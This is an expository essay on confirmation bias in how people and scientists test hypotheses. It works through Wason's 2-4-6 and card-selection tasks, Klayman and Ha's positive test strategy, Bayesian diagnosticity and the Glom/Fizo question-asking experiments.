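# Confirmation bias in how scientists evaluate evidence and hypotheses

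## What it means to weigh evidence fairly

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence, without realizing it, in ways that favor a belief one already holds or a hypothesis one is considering. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and asks only about coughs and fevers may be showing it. So may a physicist who rechecks the apparatus only after an unwelcome reading. Psychologists have studied the bias in the laboratory since about 1960. Philosophers of science have worried about it for much longer, because scientists routinely judge the evidence for and against their own ideas.

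Confirmation bias is unwitting. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological literature, contrasts it with the work of an attorney, who knowingly makes the case for one side. Someone with confirmation bias builds the same kind of case while believing that he or she is weighing the evidence. Nickerson admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, finds advocacy defensible within an openly adversarial procedure, such as a trial, but problematic where the parties have not agreed to one. Fraud, the deliberate invention or concealment of evidence, is distinct from both bias and advocacy.

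Confirmation bias also differs from the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for an expectation that makes itself true. In a 1977 experiment that Nickerson describes, men talked by telephone with women whom the experimenters had described as attractive or unattractive. The men behaved differently towards the two groups, and the women described as attractive gave more appealing responses. The evidence itself changed, and a listener who didn't know the descriptions could have noticed. In a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, by contrast, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed she came from a well-off home rated her abilities above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor one rated them below it. The recording could not respond to the viewers' expectations, so the difference must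 have come from the viewers.

Francis Bacon wrote in *The new Organon* in 1620 that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it". He told of a man in a temple whose hosts showed him pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, then asked whether he now acknowledged the gods' power. The man asked where he could see the pictures of those who had drowned after their vows. A modern note to the 1645 edition of Bacon's *Novum organum scientiarum* traces the story to Cicero, whose sceptic asks only about people who drowned. Bacon added that the drowned had also made vows, which makes the question better because anyone who wants to know whether vows work has to compare the vow-makers who lived with those who died.

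Bacon thought that the same error crept into the sciences "with far more subtlety", with the first conclusion influencing all later ones. He attributed the error partly to people protecting beliefs they enjoy, and partly to their being more impressed by affirmative instances than negative ones, even when enjoyment plays no part. Nickerson likewise distinguishes between motivated and unmotivated forms of the bias.

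### Searching, interpreting, remembering

The bias can affect what a person looks for, how they interpret what they find, and what they later recall. Suppose an interviewer wants to find out whether a job candidate is emotionally stable and asks, "What do you do to keep calm in pressure situations?" Almost any answer will sound like stability, while a question about how the candidate shows nervousness would give the opposite impression just as easily. Darley and Gross's viewers illustrate bias in interpretation, since everyone received the same evidence. For bias in recall, Nickerson cites a mock-jury study in which participants were more likely to remember a statement as trial evidence if it fitted the verdict they had chosen, even when nobody had made that statement at the trial.

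Teovanović and Berthet (2024), in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, measured bias at all three stages (search, weighing evidence and memory) in the same 200 people, recruited in France. They adapted three standard reasoning tasks, making a version of each task for each stage. A participant's score was the difference between their responses to confirming and disconfirming items. Bias was largest in search, at 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in memory and 0.31 in weighing. In the interview task, for example, participants picked 54% of the confirming questions and 37% of the disconfirming ones, but they rated the two kinds of evidence as about equally informative (84% and 82%) and remembered them equally well.

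The ranking deserves some caution because the original tasks measured search and the researchers derived the other versions from them, so the weaker effects may partly reflect weaker measures. Of the three stages, the evidence for bias is probably weakest for memory. An earlier study that the researchers cite, which used a single method throughout, also found the most bias in search but found none in memory. *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory* (2023) reports, from meta-analyses, that people remember uncongenial information only slightly worse than congenial information.

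It is less settled whether a person who is biased at one stage tends to be biased at the others. Teovanović and Berthet found modest correlations and concluded that the three biases are related but fairly independent. In the same year, *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) reported that a common factor underlay measurements from different tasks, "at least to some extent".

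### How much a piece of evidence is worth

To say that someone gives evidence too much or too little weight, one needs some idea of the right weight. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies one. Suppose that a patient has either disease A or disease B, and that the doctor learns of a symptom, E. In its odds form the rule is:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

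The left side is the odds on A against B after the doctor learns of the symptom. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, which come from each disease's prior probability, meaning how probable the doctor thought it was at that point. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the symptom if the patient has A divided by its probability if the patient has B.

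If 30 of 100 patients have disease A, the other 70 have disease B, and 80% of each group has a fever, then 24 patients with A and 56 with B have a fever. The chance that a feverish patient has A is therefore 24 in 80, or 30%, the same as before the fever was considered. The likelihood ratio is 80/80, or 1, so the fever doesn't change the odds. A doctor who reasons "most people with A have a fever, this patient has a fever, so it looks like A" is right that most people with A have a fever, but this doesn't help distinguish A from B because fever is equally common in both.

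If a rash occurs in 80% of patients with A and 20% of those with B, then 24 of the patients with the rash have A and 14 have B, so the chance of A rises to 63%. The likelihood ratio is 4. The figure for A is the same 80% as before, so the difference comes entirely from the figure for B.

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence separates one hypothesis from its rivals. The further the likelihood ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more diagnostic the evidence is. Diagnosticity always depends on which rivals are being compared. A fever that is equally common in diseases A and B doesn't help distinguish between them, but it might separate both very well from a third disease that never causes fever.

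People often gather or use evidence about one hypothesis without asking how probable that evidence is under its rivals, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. In a task that Nickerson takes from Michael Doherty and Clifford Mynatt, participants must decide whether a patient with symptoms X and Y has disease A or disease B. They learn how common X is among people with A. They can then learn either how common Y is among people with A or how common X is among people with B. Only the second fact completes a likelihood ratio, but most people choose the first. They have no stake in the diagnosis, yet they stay with the focal hypothesis, the one they happen to be considering.

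One result of a test can also be more diagnostic than the other. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, imagines a planet where two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos, live in equal numbers. Ten per cent of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. If a creature says that it wears one, the chance that it is a Glom falls from 50% to 17%. If it says that it does not, the chance rises only to 64%. But the second answer is more common (70% of creatures would give it), and the average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 50%. The same is true of any test, so someone who interprets both answers correctly cannot expect, before asking, that the answer will on average favour the Glom hypothesis.

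McKenzie reserves the term "confirmation bias" for testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically leads to overconfidence in it. By this definition, asking one-sided questions wastes effort but need not mislead, as long as the person allows for the one-sidedness when interpreting the answers.

### What a bias departs from

All attention is selective, so showing that someone selected certain evidence does little to establish bias. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) cites the psychologist Macdougall, who made this point in 1906. He thought selection was harmless once people acknowledged it, and worried instead about distortions in how they evaluate the evidence they select. MacCoun observes that if two referees reach opposite verdicts on the same manuscript, we can't tell from the disagreement which of them is biased, and both may be wrong. A charge of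 bias therefore needs a standard to judge against, and the literature offers three main candidates.

The oldest standard in the experimental work is falsification, which means finding a case that shows a hypothesis is wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to do this. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Bacon had already called the negative instance "the more forcible of the two". On this view, a hypothesis gains credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and a researcher who collects only confirming cases has not tested it. Peter Wason, whose number-puzzle experiments of 1960 began the modern research, judged his participants by Popper's standard.

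Falsification is a demanding standard and sometimes an awkward one. A single patient getting worse does not refute the hypothesis that a drug helps most patients. An apparent refutation can also be a mistake. McKenzie asks whether a person who hears someone assert that the Earth is cone-shaped should become less sure of its actual shape or dismiss the report, and falsification alone does not answer that question.

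Bayesian updating, the second candidate, handles degrees of support. In *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom use it both to prescribe how people should evaluate hypotheses and to describe where their reasoning departs from the rule. Researchers in the 1960s tested people's updating with bags of coloured chips, for example one with 60% red chips and another with 40%. Participants saw some draws and estimated how likely each bag was to be the source. Hahn and Harris recount that these estimates generally moved in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as conservatism. Conservatism is an error by Bayes' rule, but it isn't confirmation bias unless the error favours one hypothesis.

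The rule leaves the prior probability open, so two scientists can disagree sharply without either having mishandled the evidence. Suppose one researcher starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a theory and another with 9 to 1 against, and both read a study with a likelihood ratio of 4. The first moves from 90% to 97% and the second from 10% to 31%. MacCoun calls this kind of reading "skeptical processing" and counts it as arguably legitimate, though he notes that philosophers and statisticians dispute the use of personal priors, and that for a Bayesian the prior is "an open door to personal bias". The researchers would be more clearly at fault if they assigned the study different likelihood ratios only because one of them liked the result.

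The third candidate is the practical harm that errors cause. People often test a hypothesis to decide what to do, and one mistake may be far worse than the other. MacCoun proposes acting on the hypothesis when its probability exceeds the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If eating a poisonous mushroom is 99 times as bad as throwing away a good one, a person should eat only when more than 99% sure that the mushroom is safe. This rule is sensible even though it demands much more evidence for one side than for the other. But MacCoun adds that unequal harms can justify only different decisions, not different judgments of how diagnostic the evidence is.

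The same conduct can meet one standard and fail another. Nickerson cites the psychologist James Friedrich's example of an employer who suspects that extroverts make the best salespeople, checks only extroverts, finds that they sell well and hires nobody else. By Popper's standard, she has avoided the cases most likely to prove her wrong, the introverts who might sell just as well. By Bayes' rule, she has only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. But if her aim was to avoid hiring bad salespeople, she has achieved it. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) extends this practical defence to the limits of memory. It models an observer who gathers evidence step by step to decide between two hypotheses, and shows that under particular conditions an optimal amount of confirmation bias minimises the memory required and reduces the probability of error exponentially.

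These choices of standard lead to four positions. Joshua Klayman argues, first with Young-Won Ha in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), that much of the apparent bias comes from a way of testing that often works well, and that the term "confirmation bias" covers several different tendencies. Nickerson sees one broad, pervasive bias that takes many forms. The third position, a Bayesian one, is that doubting a surprising result can be rational, and the fourth, a social one, is that a scientific community can be reliable even if its members are biased. The positions differ on what causes the bias, whether trained scientists show it, how it affects unfamiliar hypotheses, and whether training or institutional rules can reduce it.

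## Klayman and Ha's case that testing expected cases is often sensible

Klayman's defence of ordinary hypothesis testing began as a reply to a famous experiment by Wason. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. They wrote down further sets of three numbers, or triples, with a reason for each choice, and after each triple he told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

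The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong rule was that the numbers went up in twos. A student with that idea might try 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 1-3-5, hear "yes" each time, and announce that rule. Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried 3.7 triples on average, compared with 8.0 for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triple that conflicted with any reason they had written down. The result has held up. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) puts the usual success rate at the first attempt at about 20%.

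After hearing that they were wrong, ten of the 22 students found the rule at their second announcement. But in more than half of cases, the next triple after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. For example, one woman's second rule was that the middle number is the average of the other two, and her third was that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a spell's failure on mispronunciation.

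He regarded the task as a miniature scientific problem, with each triple as an experiment, and concluded that "very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs" when a situation doesn't look scientific. He thought they lacked Popper's willingness to try to falsify a hypothesis.

### What a triple reveals about its author

In 1962 another psychologist, Wetherick, objected that a triple doesn't reveal why someone chose it. Nickerson gives the example of 3-5-7. A student who thinks the numbers go up in twos might choose it hoping for a "yes". Another might choose it to try to refute the idea that the numbers have to be even, which a "yes" would do.

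Wason's students did write down their reasons, and these partly support Wetherick. One man, aged 23, tried 7-9-11 to see what happened "with numbers not divisible by two". The triple goes up in twos, so it looks like a search for confirmation, but it could also eliminate a rival rule about even numbers. He then tried two triples that were out of order, but he announced his first rule, the usual wrong one, without first trying an ascending triple with uneven gaps. Wason replied to Wetherick with new analyses and experiments, in which some participants showed that they understood falsification and many did not.

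Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, agreed with Wetherick. They suggested that a student who believes the rule is "even numbers" may temporarily assume that this is false, adopt "odd numbers" instead, and propose a triple that fits the new hypothesis. An experimenter who sees only that the triple fits the student's current hypothesis will count it as confirmation. Farris and Revlin therefore compared each hypothesis with the student's earlier ones, and concluded that students reasoned this way when they had to invent hypotheses as well as test them. Their work makes it hard to infer a wish to confirm from the triples alone, but it doesn't explain why so many students announced a wrong rule so soon.

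### Which cases can prove a hypothesis wrong

Klayman and Ha accept that people mostly try triples that fit their hypothesis. They call this a positive test, which examines a case that should have the property in question if the hypothesis is true. For someone who thinks the numbers go up in twos, 6-8-10 is a positive test. A negative test examines a case that should lack the property, such as 2-4-7. Wason had treated a shortage of negative tests as a failure to seek falsification. But Popper advised looking for the cases most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong, and those may be positive tests.

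Let H be the set of cases that fit the hypothesis and T the set that fit the true rule. The hypothesis is wrong if H contains cases outside T (false positives) or T contains cases outside H (misses). A positive test checks a case in H, so it can reveal only a false positive, while a negative test checks a case outside H and can reveal only a miss. Which kinds of error exist depends on how the two sets overlap. Throughout the table, the hypothesis is "going up in twos".

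| Relation of H to T | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test falsify? | Can a negative test falsify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H inside T | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| H and T overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| H around T | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| H and T disjoint | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |

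(The example 2-4-6 rules out the last arrangement in Wason's own task. If H and T coincide, the hypothesis is right and no test can falsify it.)

So there is only one kind of error that positive tests can never expose, and Wason chose it to show the danger of relying on confirming evidence. Testing only cases that are expected to fail can be just as misleading. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials sell its products, when in fact only prime-time commercials do. If it tests only methods it expects to fail, such as magazine advertisements, they will all fail, and it will never learn that its belief is too broad. To find out, it has to run some television commercials outside prime time, which it expects to work.

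### Why rarity favours the positive test

People testing a real hypothesis seldom know which of these arrangements they are in, so Klayman and Ha asked which test is more likely to falsify a wrong hypothesis. For a case chosen at random from the relevant group, the chances are:

Positive test: P(not T given H)

Negative test: P(T given not H)

Suppose that 50 people in a population of 1,000 have a disease (set T), and that a doctor's hypothesis about who has it picks out 50 people (set H), of whom 30 are ill. If the doctor examines someone the hypothesis picks out, she has a 40% chance (20 in 50) of finding a healthy person, which would falsify the hypothesis. If she examines someone it doesn't pick out, she has about a 2% chance (20 in 950) of finding a sick person, which would also falsify it.

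The hypothesis makes 20 errors of each kind. This is no accident of the example: when H and T are the same size, removing the part they share leaves equal numbers on both sides. But the false positives are among 50 people and the misses are among 950, so a false positive is 19 times as easy to find. In general, when H and T are the same size:

P(not T given H) / P(T given not H) = (1 − P(H)) / P(H)

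The ratio is above 1 whenever the property belongs to fewer than half of all cases. The positive test therefore has the better chance when the property is rare and the hypothesis is about as broad as the truth.

If the property is common, a negative test is more likely than a positive test to falsify the hypothesis. When H and T each cover 95% of all cases and overlap in 93%, a positive test falsifies the hypothesis about 2% of the time and a negative test does so 40% of the time. Klayman and Ha think this seldom matters, because people tend to frame their questions around whatever is unusual. For example, if 80% of a population had a disease, researchers would look for the causes of immunity.

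The breadth of the hypothesis matters more. A hypothesis that is too broad doesn't make positive tests less useful as long as it covers no more than half of all cases, because it only adds false positives, which positive tests can find. A hypothesis that is too narrow can make positive tests useless. Suppose the doctor's hypothesis picks out only 10 of the 1,000 people. If nine of them are ill, a positive test still falsifies the hypothesis 10% of the time, against about 4% for a negative test. If all ten are ill, a positive test can never falsify it, while a negative test still does so about 4% of the time. Wason's students were in this last position. The property was rare enough to favor positive tests, since only about one triple in six is in increasing order if the numbers come from a large range. But their hypothesis was far too narrow, and every triple that fit it also fit the true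 rule.

It is harder to say how often real hypotheses are about the right breadth. Klayman and Ha support the rarity condition with examples such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. For breadth, they plausibly assume that people will not put much faith in a hypothesis they believe greatly overpredicts or underpredicts. But people have to know roughly how common the property is to notice such an error. Wason's students had seen only one triple, which happened to have several striking features that the rule did not require.

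### Starting from the known cases

Wason's task also allowed only half of what Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy. The other half is to start with cases known to have the property and check whether they fit the hypothesis. A doctor can examine people already diagnosed with the disease and see whether her hypothesis would have picked them out. In the example above, it would have missed 20 of the 50, so each such test also has a 40% chance of falsifying the hypothesis. These tests can find misses, which examining cases inside H cannot.

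Klayman and Ha give the example of meteorologists trying to learn which weather conditions produce tornadoes. They can visit places that have the suspected conditions and see whether tornadoes form, and they can visit places where tornadoes have struck and find out what the conditions were. Both methods are better than studying calm places if tornadoes are rare and the hypothesis is neither much too broad nor much too narrow. Wason's students could use the second method only on the single triple he gave them. If he had read out a few more triples that fitted his rule, such as 1-18-23, they would soon have dropped the idea that the numbers had to go up by two.

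Sometimes one kind of error also matters more than the other. With a serious infectious disease, a missed case may do much more harm than an unnecessary treatment, so doctors should check people who tested negative even though most of those checks will find nothing. There is some evidence that people respond to such stakes. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* describes a version of the number task in which the triples had practical benefits. Participants tested more diligently and creatively when the more valuable triples were those that broke the rule rather than those that fitted it.

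Most real evidence is also less clear-cut than Wason's answers. Even the best available rule for predicting a disease will be wrong about some patients, so one exception doesn't show that a rule isn't the best. Klayman and Ha therefore worked out how much each kind of test should be expected to change a person's belief that the hypothesis is the best one possible. This depends on how far the chance of finding an exception exceeds the rate of exceptions under the best possible rule. Suppose that the best rule would still be wrong about 10% of the people it picked out and 1% of the rest. The doctor's chance of finding an exception is then 30 percentage points above that minimum with a positive test (40% against 10%) and only about one point above it with a negative test (2% against 1%), so the positive test is still much the better choice.

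None of this requires people to do the calculation. Klayman and Ha suggest that people use positive testing as a default when a task is demanding or they lack specific information about it. People can do better in easier conditions, for instance when the experimenter presents the number task as a search for two rules, called DAX and MED, instead of one.

The argument supports the students' choice of triples, but not their confidence. McKenzie, following Klayman's later work, says their mistake was to interpret the answers without allowing for the fact that their tests could never have revealed a miss. After three or four answers of "yes", a student could reasonably have said that going up in twos was enough to satisfy the rule, but had no evidence that it was necessary.

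### The four cards

Wason's other well-known test of reasoning is the selection task of 1966. In one version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they would turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They can start from the cards that show letters or from those that show numbers.

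Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so those are the cards to turn. Turning the 2 is useless, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels go with even numbers. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, give the pooled results of early experiments: 46% of participants chose the A and the 2, 33% chose the A alone, and 4% chose the A and the 7.

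Klayman and Ha's account predicts the two popular answers, since the A should have an even number and the 2 is known to have one. The strategy fails here because the rule can be wrong in only one way, and turning the 2 tests for a different error. People do much better when the setting makes the relevant error obvious. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, they are much more likely to check the beer drinkers and the people under 19, and to leave the older cola drinkers alone.

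Oaksford and Chater went further and argued that choosing the 2 can be the better policy. They suggested that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger population and want to know whether the rule holds in that population. Their everyday example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. The question is whether it is better to test this by asking someone who feels sick or someone who feels well if they have eaten tripe.

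Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have eaten tripe, and that 10% of the other 900 feel sick for unrelated reasons. If the claim that tripe always makes people sick is true, 190 people are sick and 100 of them, or 53%, have eaten it. If tripe has no effect, 100 people are sick and only 10 of them have eaten it. A sick person is therefore about five times as likely to have eaten tripe if the claim is true. Among people who feel well, none have eaten tripe if the claim is true, and 10% have if tripe has no effect. Finding a healthy person who has eaten tripe would refute the claim, but even if tripe has no effect, most healthy people will say they haven't eaten it, and that answer barely changes the odds that the claim is true.

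Oaksford and Chater measure the value of a question by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove. Someone who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as before a coin toss. With the figures above, their equations give 0.76 bits for questioning a tripe eater, 0.16 for a sick person, 0.05 for a healthy person and nothing for someone who avoids tripe. These people correspond to A, 2, 7 and K in the card task, which is also the cards' order of popularity in the early experiments. If half the population eats tripe and half of the others are sick anyway, questioning a healthy person gives 0.31 bits and questioning a sick person gives only 0.02. The case for turning the 2 therefore depends on both properties being rare.

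McKenzie uses a weather forecaster in San Diego to explain why rare events are such strong evidence. Suppose it rains there on 5% of days. A perfect forecaster correctly predicts rain on one day in 20, while someone who predicts rain at random on 5% of days correctly predicts it on one day in 400. One correct forecast of rain therefore favours skill over guessing by 20 to 1. A correct forecast of sunshine favours it by only about 1.05 to 1, because the guesser will be right about most sunny days too.

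A simpler explanation of the card results is that people pick whatever the rule mentions. McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested a similar idea in 2000 by asking participants which observations best supported a hypothesis. Participants preferred the combination that the hypothesis mentioned when it was abstract. With familiar subjects, they tended to choose the combination of rare events even when the hypothesis mentioned the common ones, which a habit of matching words cannot explain. In another study, McKenzie and colleagues found that people tend to phrase their hypotheses in terms of rare events, so it is reasonable to assume, without other information, that a mentioned event is rare.

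*Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) responds to two critiques of the rarity account. Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that the model was wrong as a standard of good reasoning and did not fit some of the data. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic after all. The paper defends the approach but modifies the model to fit the data. A later review, *Optimal data selection*, concludes that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task.

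Even a perfect fit would not show which question the participants were answering. If the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, the A and the 7 are the right choice. Nickerson thinks most early experimenters meant this but did not always say so. His own analysis of the task as a question about a larger population gave results close to Oaksford and Chater's. He suggests that people in the laboratory may be using a method that works only in everyday life.

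### Falsification that nobody was looking for

Nickerson accepts that positive tests can falsify a hypothesis, but he denies that this clears people of bias. Someone who believes that the rule is "increasing numbers" may propose 6-7-8 because it fits. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the answer will be "no" and she will discover her mistake, but she was hoping for a "yes". Nickerson calls such a discovery adventitious, meaning a matter of luck. He argues that people choose triples that fit the rule they believe in, seldom "with falsification in mind", and that it is therefore fair to describe their behaviour as confirmation bias.

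The chance of finding an exception seems too predictable to call luck. In the disease example, a doctor who makes four positive tests has about an 87% chance of finding at least one exception, whatever she hopes to find. With four negative tests, she would have about an 8% chance. A person's hopes don't affect the likelihood ratio either. A "no" to 6-7-8 counts equally against "increasing numbers" whether or not the person testing it welcomes that answer.

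It is also doubtful that the experiments show that people want to confirm their hypotheses. Wetherick's objection applies to Nickerson as much as to Wason, since people may have more than one reason for proposing a triple that fits their hypothesis. In the card task, as Nickerson himself points out, a person who wanted to avoid refutation would not turn the A, because it can break the rule, and would turn only the K or the 2. But at least 90% of the participants in the early experiments turned the A. People may simply find it hard to think of negative cases, as Evans has argued.

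Nickerson's argument is stronger on what happens when the conditions change. Someone who makes positive tests out of habit, without knowing why they work, has no reason to stop when they no longer do. A university that admits only the applicants who meet its criteria can see which of them fail, but it never finds out how many of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. Klayman and Ha argue that if only a minority of applicants are capable, and the university admits about the right number, its errors will be more frequent among those it accepts than among those it rejects. They are correct, but the university needs to know how many applicants are capable, and it cannot learn that from the students it has already selected. To find out, it would have to admit some applicants it expects to fail.

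## Klayman's case that several tendencies share one name

Positive tests are often the best ones available, yet people who rely on them can still become far too confident, as Wason's students did. Klayman addressed this problem in *Varieties of Confirmation Bias*, a 1995 chapter whose argument McKenzie describes and largely accepts. Klayman argues that many of the habits psychologists had called confirmation bias systematically cause overconfidence only when a particular way of searching for evidence is combined with a particular way of interpreting it.

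Search habits include positive testing, a preference for features that are very common or very rare under the hypothesis, and a tendency to collect facts and arguments for one side. Any of these can be harmless. For example, a researcher who spends a day looking only for studies that support her theory and finds two weak ones may reasonably become less confident in it.

Habits of interpretation include judging unwelcome evidence more harshly and interpreting ambiguous evidence in favour of a preferred hypothesis. In McKenzie's example, someone across a room doesn't return our smile. We tend to think a friend didn't see us but a socially distant person snubbed us, and we are probably right in both cases. Klayman concluded that it is hard to know when such interpretations are mistaken.

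McKenzie goes further and says that neither search nor interpretation appears to produce confirmation bias by itself. This is convincing for search but less so for interpretation, because someone who counted every favourable result twice would become overconfident however she chose her tests. It is hard to show that people do this, since experimenters can seldom say how much a real piece of evidence should count. They need a task in which they can calculate the right answer.

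### Which questions people choose

Skov and Sherman devised such a task in 1986, using the Gloms and Fizos that McKenzie later borrowed. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, describe the procedure. Participants imagined meeting an invisible creature on another planet and had to find out whether it was, say, a Glom. They saw how common each of 12 features was among Gloms and among Fizos, and picked two to ask about. Here are four features of this kind, with the chance that the creature is a Glom after each answer, if the two groups are equally numerous:

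| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgles a lot | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Wears hula hoops | 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Exhales fire | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Plays the harmonica | 72% | 68% | 51% | 47% |

The first three questions are equally useful. On average, the answer to any of them should change the probability by 20 percentage points, while an answer about the harmonica should change it by only two.

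Participants strongly preferred the useful questions. They almost always chose a highly diagnostic question about a feature that pointed away from their hypothesis over a weak question about a feature that pointed towards it. Someone testing "Glom" would rather ask about hula hoops than harmonicas, and a person who mainly wanted to hear "yes" would probably not choose that way.

People's other preferences showed up when questions were equally useful. McKenzie reports that people testing the "Glom" hypothesis preferred asking about gurgling, a positive test, to asking about hula hoops. They also preferred asking about gurgling to asking about exhaling fire. Both are positive tests, but nearly all Gloms gurgle, while only half exhale fire.

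People can choose well here without Bayesian arithmetic. They can subtract one percentage from the other, which gives 40 for gurgling and 4 for the harmonica, but they need both percentages to do so. In 1993 Chadwick and Doherty gave people similar stories about these creatures in two forms. Those who saw the percentages in pairs chose diagnostic information, while those who had to decide which percentages to uncover tended to choose pseudodiagnostically, staying with one group. Doherty and colleagues made the same distinction after five further experiments with 567 students. Skov and Sherman's result therefore offers only limited reassurance about research, because scientists rarely start with a table that shows how probable each result is under the rival theories.

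### Treating unequal answers as equal

People can still misread the answer to a well-chosen question. Suppose there are 100 Gloms and 100 Fizos, and someone testing whether a creature is a Glom asks if it gurgles. Ninety Gloms and 50 Fizos would say "yes", so a creature that says "yes" has a 64% chance (90 in 140) of being a Glom. Ten Gloms and 50 Fizos would say "no", so a creature that says "no" has an 83% chance (50 in 60) of being a Fizo. "No" is much stronger evidence than "yes", but it is also rarer, since only 60 of the 200 creatures would say it.

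Now suppose the questioner changes her confidence by 20 points after either answer. She becomes 70% confident of a Glom after "yes" and 30% confident after "no". Because 70% of creatures say "yes", her confidence in "Glom" will average 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 58%. It should average 50%, since half the creatures are Gloms. On average, she has become too confident in the hypothesis she was testing, although her question was as good as any available and she may not have cared which answer she got.

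The error is easier to see with several questions. Suppose three features are each present in 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos, and occur independently within each group. A creature answers "yes" to two and "no" to one. Someone who counts answers will lean towards "Glom". But each "yes" multiplies the odds on a Glom by 1.8, and the "no" divides them by 5, so the odds are 0.65 to 1 and the creature is more likely a Fizo. It takes three "yes" answers to outweigh one "no". Likewise, if a scientist's theory gave a result a 90% chance and its rival gave it 50%, a failed prediction should lower the odds on her theory much more than a successful one raises them.

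Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, found that people do make this mistake, though not to the full extent of the example. Their participants were sensitive to diagnosticity when choosing questions, but not sensitive enough to how much two answers to the same question differed in strength. In problems like these, the difference should have been 19 percentage points, and participants judged it to be 6 on average. McKenzie reports that for a question like the one about hula hoops, where "no" supports "Glom", participants put the chance of a Glom at 62% after "no" (the correct figure is 64%) and 27% after "yes" (the correct figure is 17%).

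Weighted by how often each answer occurs, those estimates average 51.5%, so one question would produce a drift of only 1.5 percentage points. The participants were too cautious about both answers, and their caution about the favourable one partly offset the effect of their caution about the other. The drift could still matter over a long series of questions if the errors were consistently in the same direction.

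### Why the answers look alike

Slowiaczek and colleagues thought that people were confusing the value of an answer with the value of the question. Subtracting percentages encourages this confusion. 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle, while 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos don't. The difference is 40 points in both cases, so both answers seem equally informative.

Rusconi and McKenzie (2013), in *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing*, noticed a problem with this explanation in the 1992 data. If people subtracted, they should have been equally insensitive whichever answer was stronger. Instead, they judged the answers to differ by 11 points when "yes" was stronger and by only 2 to 4 points when "no" was stronger. To find out why, Rusconi and McKenzie gave 110 students in San Diego a set of features and answers, and asked them to judge the chances in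 100 that the creature was a Glom or a Fizo.

One feature occurred in 98% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos. When the answer was "yes, the creature has the feature", the students put the chance that it was a Glom at about 66%, which was correct. When the answer was "no", they put the chance that it was a Fizo at about 61%, but the correct figure was 96%. With a representative mix of creatures, their confidence in "Glom" would have averaged 59% instead of 50%, a much larger drift than the one in the 1992 estimates.

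The students also treated "yes" and "no" differently when the two answers were equally strong evidence. When a feature occurred in 85% of Gloms and 15% of Fizos, their estimates were about 8 points higher after "yes". Subtraction can't explain this difference, which Rusconi and McKenzie attribute to the feature-positive effect, a tendency to give more weight to a feature's presence than to its absence. The students may have been following everyday experience, in which most features are rare, so finding one is more informative than not finding it.

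Rusconi (2010), in *Search and Evaluation Strategies in Belief Revision*, proposed another shortcut, in which people average the prior probability of the hypothesis with the probability of the answer if the hypothesis is true. For the gurgling question, this gives 70% after "yes" (midway between 50 and 90) and 30% after "no" (midway between 50 and 10). These are the same estimates made by the questioner who drifted to 58%.

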